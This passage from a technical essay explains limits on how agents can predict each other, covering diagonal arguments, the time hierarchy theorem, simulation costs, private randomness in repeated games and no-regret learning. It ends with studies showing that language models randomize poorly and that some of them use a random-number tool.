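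Making the predictor more powerful than a program does not generally help. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, derives a limit on mutual prediction that would hold even in a finite universe without chaos or quantum effects, and even for devices more powerful than any Turing machine. A device called a reflective oracle partly avoids the problem by randomizing its answers in the difficult cases.

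David Wolpert defines an "inference device" as anything that one can set up with a question about the world and that ends up in a state meaning yes or no. It infers a quantity if, for each possible value, some way of setting it up guarantees a correct answer to whether the quantity has that value. The definition is generous because it counts even answers that are right by accident. Suppose one device, Bob, is asked whether another, Alice, will be answering yes at a certain time, and Alice is asked whether Bob will *not* be answering yes at that time. Bob is right only if their answers agree, and Alice is right only if they differ, so they cannot both be right. This is matching pennies again, with Bob as the predictor and Alice as the evader.

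The theorem applies only to distinguishable devices, meaning that any question to one is compatible with any question to the other. Two devices whose questions depend on each other may be able to infer each other. Even in a set of distinguishable devices, one may be able to infer all the others. A related result in *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) is that no universe can contain more than one "strong" device, Wolpert's analog of the universal Turing machine, which can run any program. The theorem rules out a guarantee that Alice and Bob will both be right on every question, but it doesn't establish how often they will be wrong, and they might still predict each other very well on most days.

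A similar obstacle arises in players' beliefs, even before anyone computes anything. Game theorists often describe players by what they believe about each other's moves, about each other's beliefs, and so on. *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games* (Brandenburger and Keisler, 2006) shows that no model of a certain kind can include all such beliefs. In its example, Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

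The sentence depends on the difference between believing and assuming. *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* (2010) defines both in terms of the states that one player considers possible for the other. Ann believes a statement about Bob if it holds in all the states she considers possible for him. She assumes it if it also holds in no other states. An assumption is therefore a player's strongest belief, the one that implies all the others.

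*A Non-Self-Referential Paradox in Epistemic Game Theory* (2016) shows that a contradiction arises when Ann thinks Bob assumes precisely that she believes his assumption is wrong. If she does believe it is wrong, she knows that she does, so she must think his assumption is correct. If she does not, she knows that the assumption she attributes to him is false, so she does believe it is wrong.

Brandenburger and Keisler conclude that if players can use the same language as the theorist who studies them, they can think about some statements that they cannot assume. *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026) likens the paradox to G. E. Moore's sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe it", which may be true although the speaker cannot consistently believe it. On this reading, Bob may assume that Ann believes his assumption is wrong, but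 Ann cannot believe that he assumes this.

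## The time it takes to simulate an equal

Diagonal arguments put no time limit on the predictor or the evader, but most contests have a deadline. If a counterpart must move within *T* steps, a predictor that has the text of its program can always learn the move by simulation, which means running the program or a copy of it step by step. The halting problem doesn't prevent this, because the predictor can stop after *T* simulated steps. The remaining limit is the time the simulation takes. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the basic theorem about this in 1965, in a pioneering paper of complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require.

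### The time hierarchy theorem

*Lecture Notes 5* (Bun, 2023) states the time hierarchy theorem for two time budgets, *f* and *g*, which depend on the input's length *n*. If *f*(*n*) log *f*(*n*) grows more slowly than *g*(*n*), then some decision problem (a problem with a yes-or-no answer for every input) can be solved in time *g* but not in time *f*. Here "time *f*" means at most some fixed multiple of *f*(*n*) steps.

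The proof needs a universal simulator U, a program that can run any other program from its text. If a program M takes *f*(*n*) steps, U needs at most *c* · *f*(*n*) log *f*(*n*) steps to simulate it, where *c* depends on M but not on the input. One can use U to write a program D that works as follows.

1. D takes an input *x* of length *n* and treats it as the text of a program.
2. D has U run that program on the input *x*, and stops U after *g*(*n*) steps.
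3. If U has output "yes", D answers no. In every other case D answers yes.

D takes about *g*(*n*) steps, so the problem it solves can be solved in time *g*. Suppose that some program M gives the same answers as D within time *f*. Adding useless symbols to the end of M's text does not change what M does, so M has texts of every large length. Because *g* outgrows *f* log *f*, U can finish simulating M within *g*(*n*) steps once the text is long enough. On that text, D gives the opposite of M's answer, which contradicts the assumption that their answers are the same.

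*Diagonalization* (Arora and Barak, 2006) covers the case where *f* is *n* and *g* is *n*^1.5. D stops simulating M after *n*^1.4 steps. If M's constant and the simulator's constant multiply to 10, a text of a million symbols is long enough for the simulation to finish, because it takes about 199 million steps and D allows about 251 million.

M is meant to predict D's answer in every situation *x*. Without time limits, every predictor fails on some program, but no single program makes them all fail. If the predictors are limited to a time budget *f*, each of them fails to predict the same program, D, in at least one situation, because D has more time than they do.

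The budgets must be functions that a program can compute within the budget itself, or D could not stop on time. The theorem is false without this condition. As Bun notes, the gap theorem of Allan Borodin and Boris Trakhtenbrot shows that there is a budget *f* for which raising the number of steps from *f* to 2^*f* makes no new problem solvable.

### Where the logarithm comes from

A Turing machine may have several tapes, each with its own reading head, and a simulator with a fixed number of tapes must be able to run machines that have more. If the simulator stores all their tapes on one of its own, the simulated heads can move far apart, and it may have to cross everything written so far to simulate each step. Simulating *t* steps can therefore take about *t*² steps, which is why the 1965 theorem had a squared gap.

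In 1966, Fred Hennie and Stearns found a faster method that uses two tapes. Their simulator shifts the stored symbols so that those under the heads stay lined up in one place, instead of traveling to the heads. It stores the rest in zones that double in size with distance from that place, and leaves spare room in each zone so that most shifts affect only the nearest ones. A zone of 2ⁱ cells needs rearranging about once every 2ⁱ simulated steps, and rearranging it takes about 2ⁱ steps, so each zone adds a constant amount of work per simulated step on average. There are about log *t* zones, so each simulated step takes about log *t* steps on average.

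Salamon and Wehar (2026), in *A Different Proof of the Time Hierarchy Theorem*, recount that Martin Fürer removed the logarithm in 1982 for machines with a fixed number of tapes. Removing it for an unlimited number seems to require improving on Hennie and Stearns's method. Salamon and Wehar's proof replaces D's problem with that of finding, given *n*, the first program on a numbered list that, when started without input, halts after at least *n* and at most *t*(*n*) steps. No program can compute the answer in time that grows more slowly than *t*(*n*). Predicting when programs will stop is therefore hard even if none of them is designed to contradict the prediction.

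A predictor that must be right about every counterpart with *T* steps can use universal simulation, which takes about *T* log *T* steps. It can't do much better, because if it took far fewer than *T* steps, a counterpart would have time to run it and do the opposite of what it predicted.

### Two equals that simulate each other

Lewis and Richardson supposed that reproducing another's calculation takes at least one step more than the original. A universal simulator instead multiplies the number of steps, which strengthens their contradiction. Suppose that agent A can take at most *a* steps before acting, that B can take at most *b*, and that simulating either in full takes *c* times as many steps as the original, where *c* is greater than 1. A can simulate B only if *a* ≥ *cb*, and B can simulate A only if *b* ≥ *ca*. If both held, *a* would have to be at least *c*²*a*, which is impossible.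 So at most one of them can simulate the other in full before acting, and if *a* = *b*, neither can.

If A and B each have 10¹⁵ steps, A can simulate only the first 2 × 10¹³ of B's steps, or 2% of them. The base-2 logarithm of 10¹⁵ is about 50, so, ignoring constants, A would need 5 × 10¹⁶ steps to simulate B in full.

If B spends those steps simulating A, which is itself simulating B, the simulations nest. B's first 2 × 10¹³ steps simulate only 4 × 10¹¹ of A's, which in turn simulate only 8 × 10⁹ of B's. If the factor stays at 50, less than one step is left at the ninth level, and no simulated agent has reached a decision. Even unlimited time would only add more levels, because each agent has to wait for the one it is simulating to decide.

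The nesting ends if the innermost agent follows a simple rule and simulates nobody, like the level-0 player in the train chase. (It can also end if each simulation stops at random with some probability.) Suppose the simple rule takes a million steps. A level-1 player then needs 50 million steps to simulate it, and each further level multiplies the number of steps by 50. Level 5 takes about 3 × 10¹⁴ steps and level 6 about 1.6 × 10¹⁶, so an agent limited to 10¹⁵ steps can reach level 5 but not level 6. If two such agents both reason as deeply as they can, each correctly predicts a level-4 player but is facing a level-5 player.

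### Shortcuts and faster predictors

The theorem concerns the worst case. Bun's proof pads M's text with zeros to make one input of each large length *n*, and M errs on that input. The theorem doesn't rule out that M is right about the rest of the 2ⁿ inputs of that length.

The limit applies to predictors that must handle every counterpart. A particular counterpart may be easy to predict even if it runs for a long time. For example, a program that counts to 10¹⁵ and then shows heads uses all its allotted time, yet anyone who reads its code can predict its choice in a moment, without simulating each step. An agent that has spent a long time deciding is therefore not necessarily hard to predict, although cryptographers have designed computations that they believe nobody can speed up.

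The theorem does not apply to a predictor with enough extra time. With 5 × 10¹⁶ steps, again ignoring constants, it can simulate any counterpart that has 10¹⁵ steps, including one that would do the opposite of whatever is predicted but cannot reproduce the prediction in time.

### Counterparts that toss coins

Many algorithms use random bits. A bounded-error algorithm answers correctly with probability at least 2/3 on every input. Running it repeatedly and taking the majority answer can bring that probability as close to 1 as needed. Such algorithms should also solve more problems when they have more time, but nobody has proved it.

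The difficulty arises in D's last step, when it reverses the answer of the program it simulates. If that program answers yes with probability 1/2, so does D, and D no longer has bounded error. D cannot screen out such programs beforehand, because no algorithm can decide whether a randomized program has bounded error on all inputs.

Boaz Barak got around this in 2002 by giving the algorithms advice, meaning a few extra bits that depend only on the length of the input. He needed about log log *n* bits. Lance Fortnow and Rahul Santhanam reduced this to a single bit in 2004, and nobody has eliminated that bit. Barak also showed that a hierarchy without advice would follow if BPP had a complete problem. BPP is the class of problems that bounded-error algorithms solve in polynomial time, and a complete problem is one in the class to which all the others reduce. *Oblivious Complexity Classes Revisited*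 (2025) describes another possible route, through a randomized method that estimates how often a circuit outputs 1 and nearly always gives the same estimate for the same circuit. *Consequences of Polylogarithmic Membership Comparability for SAT* (2026) still lists only results that depend on advice, an unproved condition or a promise.

A promise problem excludes some inputs, and an algorithm need not have bounded error on them. Textbooks had long treated the time hierarchy for such problems as known, but He (2025), in *A note on a hierarchy theorem for promise-BPTIME*, found no written proof and saw that the usual diagonal argument does not directly give one. If the simulated program has no clear answer on an input, neither does its reversal, so there is no contradiction. In the paper's proof, the evader sets aside a range of input lengths for each predictor M, with the last length exponentially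 larger than the first. At every length but the last, it copies M's answer for the next length up. At the last length, it has time to try every sequence of coin tosses that M could make at the first length, and it gives the opposite of M's answer at that first length.

If M were right at every length in the range, all the answers would be the same, but the last is the opposite of the first. If M has no clear answer at some lengths, the evader still has a clear answer at the largest of them, because it copies M's clear answer at the next length or, at the end of the range, has its answer fixed by the rule. M is therefore wrong at that length.

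### Predicting the odds

Asking the predictor for a probability avoids the trouble with bounded error, because every randomized program that halts shows heads with some probability, even if that probability is 1/2. In the train chase, each man could compute the other's odds with a little algebra, but a counterpart may set its odds through a long computation.

*Time hierarchy theorems for distributional estimation problems* considers whether an estimator with more time can beat every estimator with less time by a fixed margin. Each estimator receives an input, tries to approximate a number attached to it, and is scored by its average squared error. According to the post, the answer is almost certainly yes, and the hard case may be estimating the average output of a randomly chosen program with the larger time budget. But the usual diagonal proof cannot establish this, because such proofs still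 work when all programs may consult the same oracle, a device that answers certain questions in one step, and the claim fails with a reflective oracle. A fast estimator can use that oracle to approximate the average output of any program, however slow, by asking whether it is above 1/2 and then halving the remaining interval with each further question. This oracle is itself random, and the post notes that a deterministic one would make the argument more convincing.

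In the discussion under the post, a participant derives a version of the hierarchy from the result with one bit of advice. That result gives a hard problem that a slower algorithm can solve with the advice bit. Fixing the bit at 0 or at 1 turns the slower algorithm into two ordinary randomized programs, each with some probability of answering yes on each input. If fast estimators could approximate both probabilities on every input, a fast algorithm could use the advice bit to choose between the estimators and solve the hard problem, which the result rules out. So for at least one of the programs, no fast estimator approximates the probability well on every input. This conclusion doesn't need the advice bit, because each program has a probability of answering yes whether or not its error is bounded.

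*Time hierarchies for sampling distributions* proves a related result about imitation. For any polynomial time limit, there are lotteries over two outcomes that some slower polynomial-time algorithm can sample exactly, but that no algorithm within the limit can sample to within a distance noticeably below 1/2. Distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two lotteries assign to the same event. A fair coin is always within 1/2 of any two-outcome lottery, so the faster imitator can guarantee hardly more accuracy than a coin. Making the counterpart random therefore does not make its probabilities quick to find, although a player who randomizes for safety often uses simple ones.

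### Simulating with less memory

A simulation also needs memory. The simplest method stores every cell the simulated machine has used, which may be as many as *t* cells after *t* steps. In the 1970s, John Hopcroft, Wolfgang Paul and Leslie Valiant reduced this to about *t*/log *t*, and for fifty years nobody did much better for machines with several tapes. *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (Williams, 2025) reduced it to about the square root of *t* log *t*. For a counterpart that runs for 10¹⁵ steps, the 1970s method needs about 2 × 10¹³ cells and the new one about 220 million, ignoring constant factors.

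Williams divides the run into blocks of *b* steps. Computing the result of one block requires only the stretches of tape left by a few earlier blocks, and each of those depends on a few blocks before it. These dependencies form a tree about *t*/*b* levels deep, with the last block at the root. Storing *b* symbols at every level would again take about *t* cells. But in 2024 James Cook and Ian Mertz published an algorithm that evaluates such trees by reusing the same *b* cells at every level and keeping only about log *b* additional bits per level. The total space is about *b* + (*t*/*b*) log *b*, which is smallest when the two terms are about equal, with *b* near the square root of *t* log *t*.

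The simulation saves memory but takes an enormous amount of time. It does not keep the results of earlier blocks, so it recomputes them whenever it needs them. To reuse memory, the Cook–Mertz algorithm also replaces each block's calculation with a polynomial that agrees with it, and evaluating that polynomial at one point takes a number of steps exponential in *b*. With *b* at 220 million, the number of steps has tens of millions of digits. A predictor with little memory and no deadline could in principle use the method, but the method is useless against an equal who moves after 10¹⁵ steps. Williams asks whether a compromise between time and memory is possible, and gives reasons to expect that finding one will be difficult.

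The theorem does not yet cover all computers either. It uses the fact that a tape head can move only to a neighboring cell. It covers a random-access machine, which can jump to any cell, only if one can work out in advance, with little computation, which cells the machine will visit. *Improved Bounds on the Space Complexity of Circuit Evaluation* (Shalunov, 2025) proves the corresponding bound for circuits, with the number of logic gates in place of the number of steps.

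Williams's result, combined with the hierarchy theorem for memory, also implies that some problems solvable with *s* cells of memory require nearly *s*² steps on a multitape machine. That theorem has no logarithmic factor, because a universal simulator needs only a constant factor more memory than the program it runs. A counterpart with a modest memory can therefore force a general predictor to take many more steps than the counterpart has memory cells, provided that the counterpart has enough time to use them.

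### Can anyone foresee a choice before it is made?

*A Turing test for free will* (Lloyd, 2013) applies the hierarchy theorem to human decisions. It treats a person or any other "decider" as a Turing machine that answers yes or no within *T* steps, with failure to answer in time counting as no. By the usual diagonal argument, any general method for predicting deciders' answers must sometimes take longer than the decider takes. Lloyd adds that a decider who tries to foresee her own choice must simulate herself, which takes longer than choosing. In his view, this explains why people feel free even if physics determines what they do.

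Lloyd also writes that anyone who wants to predict our decisions must work at least as hard as we do "on average", but the proof supports only "sometimes", because a worst-case theorem doesn't establish anything about the average decider. Lloyd gives a counterexample. At a restaurant in Santa Fe, he would study the menu at length and feel that anything was possible, but his wife always knew he would order the same half plate of chile rellenos. He also imagines a computer that simulates a brain faster than the brain runs and announces the brain's decision first. The theorem allows this because it counts steps, but a diner or a duelist has a deadline measured in seconds.

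It is unclear whether most deciders allow shortcuts like Lloyd's wife's. The physicist Stephen Wolfram has suggested that many systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can predict them without following their evolution in detail. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, conjecture that any universal machine must reproduce most programs' computations step by step to get their outputs, though they could not settle a precise version. They allow exceptions, such as programs with obvious inefficiencies, and these may differ between simulators. They also doubt that the speed of a simulation matters to free will. In their example, a computer locked in a safe works out what a cook will make for breakfast. If the correct answer threatens his freedom, it does so whether the computer finishes before or after breakfast.

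The economists Roger Koppl and J. Barkley Rosser took the title of their 2002 paper, "All That I Have to Say Has Already Crossed Your Mind", from Moriarty's words to Holmes. In their argument from relative speed, Holmes has to complete Moriarty's reasoning before Moriarty does in order to outguess him, and Moriarty has to do the same to Holmes, so each would have to be faster than the other.

This means the two men cannot both predict each other by simulation, but even the faster man may be unable to predict the slower one this way. If simulating reasoning takes 50 times as much computation as doing it, a Moriarty who thinks twice as fast as Holmes gets through only 4% of Holmes's reasoning by the time Holmes acts. He would have to think 50 times as fast to get through all of it. If Moriarty's speed is between one-fiftieth and 50 times Holmes's, neither man can simulate the other in full,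 and whichever of them predicts better must be using some other method.

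## Private randomness as a defense against a stronger predictor

Suppose Moriarty thinks a million times as fast as Holmes and has a complete description of Holmes's mind. He can simulate all of Holmes's reasoning and still have time to reach the right station. But if that reasoning ends with "toss a coin", the simulation cannot predict how the coin will land. Moriarty can toss his own coin, but it will match Holmes's only half the time.

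In matching pennies, private randomness works against any predictor. Let the evader's program read one random bit and show heads if the bit is 1 and tails if it is 0. After any computation, the predictor guesses heads with probability *g* and tails with probability 1 − *g*. The bit is fair and the guess does not depend on it, so the coins match with probability *g*/2 + (1 − *g*)/2, which is 1/2 for every *g*. The predictor therefore averages 0, the value of the game. This holds whatever the predictor's speed and memory, even if it can solve the halting problem and has read the evader's program, because the program does not determine the bit. Unlike the evader in the diagonal argument, an evader with a coin doesn't need to know which predictor it faces. In other zero-sum games, the evader replaces the fair coin with the mixed strategy guaranteed by the minimax theorem.

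The bit has to be private. Even a clue that makes the predictor right only 60% of the time earns it 0.2 pennies per round. Holmes's trick of glancing at the second hand of his watch is weak because a Moriarty who can simulate him may foresee the second at which he will look. If the evader draws the bit after the predictor has committed to a guess, no clue can arrive in time. A bit drawn a week earlier is just as good if nobody has seen it. The evader also needs enough bits for all the rounds it will play.

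### How many random bits are enough

Playing *n* rounds of matching pennies with a fair coin takes *n* random bits. Suppose the evader must play 1,000 rounds with only 100 bits. Its program must compute every move from this short seed, perhaps together with the record of play. The predictor knows the program but not which of the 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible seeds it is using. *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* (Budinich and Fortnow, 2011) describes what a predictor with unlimited computing power can do in each round.

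1. It lists the seeds that are consistent with all the evader's moves so far.
2. It runs the evader's program on each of them to find the next move.
3. It guesses the move that the majority of these seeds produce.
4. When the evader has moved, it crosses out every seed that would have produced the other move.

Each wrong guess lets the predictor rule out at least half of the remaining seeds. A hundred wrong guesses would leave only the true seed, so the predictor wins at least 900 of 1,000 rounds and averages at least 0.8 per round.

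With ordinary luck, the predictor does better. If the remaining seeds split evenly between the evader's two possible moves, the evader's move reveals one bit about the seed, and the predictor is wrong half the time. If they split unevenly, the move reveals less on average, but the predictor also errs less often. In either case, it makes at most half an error per bit revealed, on average. The seed holds only 100 bits, so the expected number of errors is at most 50 and the expected average payoff is at least 0.9. Budinich and Fortnow prove in general that against an evader with fewer than (1 − γ)*n* random bits, the predictor can average at least γ per round.

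If both players are short of bits, the game has no equilibrium, because each could secure a positive average and one player's gain is the other's loss. Budinich and Fortnow show that an approximate equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than γ per round by changing strategy, exists exactly when both players have (1 − γ)*n* random bits. In one such equilibrium, both players toss coins until their bits run out, after which one always shows heads and the other alternates. With 100 bits for 1,000 rounds, either player could gain 900 pennies by exploiting the other's predictable play in the last 900 rounds, and no other use of the bits would reduce the possible gain below 0.9 per round.

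A player can often use computation to stretch a short random seed into a longer pseudorandom sequence that real opponents can't predict, because a predictor that runs a program on 10³⁰ seeds exists only in theory. This does not work against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

Moves can also be partly random, and entropy measures how random they are in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1, a coin that always lands heads has 0, and Holmes's 40/60 lottery has about 0.97. Abraham Neyman and Daijiro Okada introduced "strategic entropy" in 1999 to measure the randomness in a strategy for a whole repeated game. As Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2015) recount in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?*, Neyman and Okada then worked out how much a player with a limited supply of randomness can secure in a long zero-sum game. The method is to find the most that a player can secure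 in a single round with each amount of entropy, and then the best average from using different amounts in different rounds.

In matching pennies, a player with limited random bits does better by using them unevenly across rounds. With 0.1 bits per round, it could make every move slightly random, but it would then show the same side 98.7% of the time and lose about 0.97 per round. If it instead tosses a fair coin in a tenth of the rounds and plays predictably in the rest, it loses an average of 0.9 per round.

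### Why some repeated games need only a few bits

Hubáček, Naor and Ullman asked whether this need for randomness extends to other games. The answer depends on whether the players can punish each other. A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can force on it.

Hubáček and colleagues' Theorem 1 covers games in which every equilibrium of a single round gives all players their minmax payoffs. All two-player zero-sum games have this property, as do some others. If a player needs at least β bits of entropy in every equilibrium of one round, that player needs at least *n*β bits in every equilibrium of *n* rounds. For a thousand train chases, Holmes would need about 971 bits.

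To see why, suppose that the players are in equilibrium over the whole game but in some round play something other than a one-round equilibrium. In the last such round, some player could gain by deviating. The others could not cancel that gain later, because the player can secure its minmax payoff in the remaining rounds, which is all it would have received anyway. This contradicts the assumption that the strategies were in equilibrium, so the players must play a one-round equilibrium in every round they actually reach, with all the randomness that requires.

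Theorem 2 covers games in which each player does better than its minmax payoff in at least one equilibrium of a single round, and in which some combination of fixed moves gives every player at least its minmax payoff. If such a game is repeated enough times, the players can reach an equilibrium using an amount of randomness that does not grow with the number of rounds.

The paper's example adds two moves, "cooperate" and "punish", to matching pennies. If both players cooperate, each gets 3. A player who shows heads or tails to a cooperator gets 6, and the cooperator loses 3. If one player punishes, both lose 3, and if both punish, each loses 4. The players cooperate in every round except the last, when each tosses a fair coin. If either departs from this plan before the last round, the other punishes until the end. Departing gains a player 3 once, but that player then loses at least 3 in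 the final round instead of averaging 0. One random bit per player is enough, however many rounds the game has.

This arrangement is impossible in a zero-sum game, because the players have no joint gain to lose. Even in the example, it saves randomness only through a threat that the punisher would rather not carry out. If only credible threats are allowed, the example again needs a random bit in every round. A single round has only one equilibrium, in which both players toss fair coins, so they will do that in the last round whatever happened before. Nobody can then punish a departure in the second-to-last round, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Hubáček and colleagues note that credible threats can still save randomness in games where a single round has two equilibria and each player's payoff differs between them.

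### No-regret learning

To use a minimax mixture, a player must know the payoffs and solve the game, and in matching pennies the mixture cannot exploit a weak opponent. No-regret learning avoids both problems with a small loss in performance. James Hannan published the first such method in 1957. A player's regret is how many more rounds it lost than it would have lost by repeating the best single action against the same moves by the opponent.

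In a widely used version, every action starts with a weight of 1, and the player picks an action at random with probabilities proportional to the weights. After each round, the player works out which actions would have lost and multiplies their weights by *e*^−η, where η is a small number fixed in advance. With *N* actions and *T* rounds, the best choice of η is √(8 ln *N*/*T*), and the expected regret is then at most √(*T* ln *N*/2). For two actions and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.024, so each loss cuts an action's weight by about 2.3%, and the expected regret is at most about 59 rounds.

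The proof bounds the sum of the weights from below and above. The sum is always at least the weight of the best action, which is *e*^−η*L* if that action would have lost *L* rounds. Each round shrinks the sum by a factor of at least *e*^(η*p* − η²/8), where *p* is the player's chance of losing that round. Together, these bounds imply that the player's expected losses exceed *L* by at most (ln *N*)/η + η*T*/8. The first term is large when η is small, because the player reacts slowly, and the second is large when η is large, because the player overreacts. The η that minimizes their sum makes each term about 29.4.

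In each round of matching pennies, exactly one of heads and tails loses for the evader, so always showing the better of the two would lose at most 5,000 rounds out of 10,000. The evader therefore expects to lose at most about 5,059 rounds, or 0.012 pennies per round on average, against any predictor. This holds even if the predictor knows the method and the current weights, as long as it cannot see the draw for the current round. If the predictor guesses heads in 6,000 rounds, always showing tails would lose only 4,000, so the evader expects to lose at most 4,059, compared with about 5,000 if it flipped a fair coin.

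The guarantee compares the player only with someone who repeats a single action. If the predictor alternates between heads and tails, an evader who noticed could win every round, but the method still guarantees only that it loses at most 5,059. The comparison also treats the opponent's moves as fixed, even when they depend on the player's. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player who always defects against an opponent who copies the player's previous move has no regret, because defecting is the better reply to each move the opponent made. Yet cooperating throughout would have earned the player 3 per round instead of 1. The method also still needs private randomness, because a predictor could simulate a deterministic learner and beat it in all 10,000 rounds.

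### What randomizing does not secure

An optimal randomized strategy guarantees a player the value of the game, but that value may be poor. If Holmes and Moriarty both play their best mixtures, Holmes still has a 48% chance of dying. A third station to choose from might help him more than a better source of randomness.

Randomizing is a mistake when one action is best whatever the counterpart does. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, a player who tosses a coin against a defector averages 0.5, while one who defects gets 1. A defector loses nothing by being perfectly predictable. Hubáček and colleagues describe another extension of matching pennies, in which every equilibrium requires random bits from both players, yet one player can hold the other to 0, the other's minmax payoff, by repeating a single safe move forever. In some other games, a player gains when its counterpart can simulate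 its mixed strategy.

Randomizing may also lower a player's payoff. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, consider rock-paper-scissors in which a player gains 1 point for a win, loses 1 for a loss, and also loses 1 for using a deterministic program or 2 for using a randomized one. Against any opponent, some fixed move does at least as well as randomizing before the deduction for the program, and its deduction is smaller. So neither player will randomize in equilibrium. But if neither randomizes, one of them can always gain by switching to the move that beats the other's, so the game has no equilibrium.

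In a second version, tossing coins doesn't lower a player's payoff, but computing beyond roughly the first 10,000 steps does. With *T* fair tosses, every probability a program can produce is a whole number divided by 2^*T*, which is never exactly 1/3. The players therefore cannot produce the exact mixture in bounded time, and again there is no equilibrium. This version matters less in practice. A player can toss two coins, assign three of the four results to rock, paper and scissors, and toss again after two tails. If the player gives up after 10,000 straight tails and plays rock, an opponent gains almost nothing from the slight bias toward rock. In the first version, too, the damage depends on how much randomizing lowers the payoff. If the reduction is 0.01 instead of 1, two players who use the uniform lottery can each gain at most 0.01 by switching strategies.

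### How well people and language models randomize

People are poor at randomizing. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) summarizes laboratory games from the 1980s onward in which subjects' combined choices often came close to equilibrium while individual subjects departed from it. A good group average doesn't protect individuals, because a predictor faces one person at a time. If half the players always show heads and the other half always show tails, the average matches the equilibrium but every player is predictable. Studies from the early 2000s found that tennis players and soccer penalty takers, who practice such games for high stakes, come closer to the equilibrium mix. Halpern and Pass suggest that imperfect randomizing may be good enough if exploiting it would take an opponent too much computation.

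Language models draw each word, or piece of a word, at random from a probability distribution. This seems to make them better equipped, but the distribution over a final answer can be so lopsided that the draw hardly matters. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model asked 200 times for a fair coin flip answered heads 85% of the time. Asked for a random number from 1 to 10, it chose 7 in 97% of calls, and from 1 to 100 it chose 42 in 78%. When told not to pick 42, it switched to 37. Five other model families also had favorite numbers, though not all the same one. An opponent who knew about the coin flips could win 0.7 pennies per round.

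*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested 11 models on 15 probability distributions. When each model produced 1,000 values per distribution through separate requests, 10 of the models failed the statistical tests on all 15. When a model produced 1,000 values in one response, the median pass rate was 7%. These tests are stricter than a game requires. A coin that lands heads 550 times in 1,000 would fail, but betting on heads would earn a predictor only 0.1 per round.

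The failures with stated probabilities are too large to excuse in this way. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked eight models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise. At 49%, the models answered "0" almost every time, and just above 50% they switched to "1". Temperature controls how much a model's word choices vary, but setting one model's temperature to the maximum had almost no effect. Yang and Zhang suspect that training on problems with a single correct answer discourages random output. When a model gave several answers in one response, the later ones compensated for the earlier ones. This brought the totals closer to the target but made the sequence more regular than chance, which a predictor can also exploit.

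The models' written reasoning often shows a good understanding of the distribution, but their samples do not follow it. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) calls this a "knowing-doing gap." Yang and Zhang found the same gap in an asymmetric version of matching pennies, where models derived the correct mixture but did not play it. When they presented a nearly identical game as a contest between a startup and a dominant firm, models tended to reason in levels instead. In one reply, Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that the rival would block the most profitable product and chose the other one, like Holmes getting off at Canterbury. A rival who could reproduce that reasoning would have blocked the other product instead.

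*Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) reports that prompts can make stronger models randomize more, especially if the prompt states that uniform random play is the equilibrium. Weaker models stay deterministic. Even strong models stopped randomizing against weak opponents, which is sensible if the opponent really is weak, but a strong opponent could pretend to be weak and exploit their predictable play.

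Foster tested six newer models on a version of matching pennies in which the predictor wins a larger prize if both players choose one particular side. The evader's payoffs do not change, so in equilibrium the predictor still chooses each side half the time. When the larger prize was eight times the base amount, the models playing the predictor chose that side in 95% to 99.7% of replies. In an experiment that Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt published in 2001, 96% of the human subjects did the same. In many replies, the model worked out the equilibrium first. In one, Gemma 4 wrote that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, continued "But since I have to pick one", and chose the side with the larger prize. When all the prizes for matching were equal, Gemma 4 chose whichever side the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies, so it appeared to mix evenly only because Foster had varied the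 order.

Anyone with access to the same model can discover such habits by running it many times, which is an easy form of prediction by simulation. A random source outside the model prevents this if the model uses it. Foster gave the models a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1. When the prompt stated the probabilities, all six used the tool almost every time, and their average error fell from 15–19 percentage points to 3 or less, about what chance alone would produce. In the game, where the models had to choose the probabilities themselves, several often did not use the tool.

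| Model | Decisions in which it drew a number, with the prize enlarged | Average error in its choice frequencies, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | nearly all | 2.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 85% | 4.8 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 94% | 5.4 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 62% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% (at the largest prize) | 12.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7% | 19.1 |

Foster estimates that an opponent who had studied a sample of replies could earn 4% to 14% more than its equilibrium payoff against the last four models in the table. Against Claude Haiku and GPT-6 Luna, the estimated gain was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Nemotron drew numbers in the evader's role but still chose the wrong mixture, so drawing a number is not enough. The prompts described a single game against an anonymous participant and did not tell the models to maximize their earnings, so the models might have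 used the tool more if the prompts had described a skilled predictor.

A model without such a tool may be able to improvise randomness. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) describes a prompting method in which the model writes a random-looking string, then derives its choice from it. In rock-paper-scissors against ten strong bots built to exploit patterns, a model using this method averaged a score near zero, although the bots saw the full history of play and the model did not. However, the bots only searched the moves for patterns. The test did not include an opponent that could run the same model with the same prompt and look for strings it writes unusually often.

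## How much more memory a player needs to predict another

An evader that tosses a fresh coin in every round of matching pennies is safe from any predictor and needs only one internal state. As Neyman remarks in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* (1997), the theory of zero-sum games between such coin-tossing automata is trivial. Memory starts to matter when fresh randomness is unavailable. In the standard model, each player randomizes only once, before play begins, when it picks the deterministic finite automaton that will play for it.

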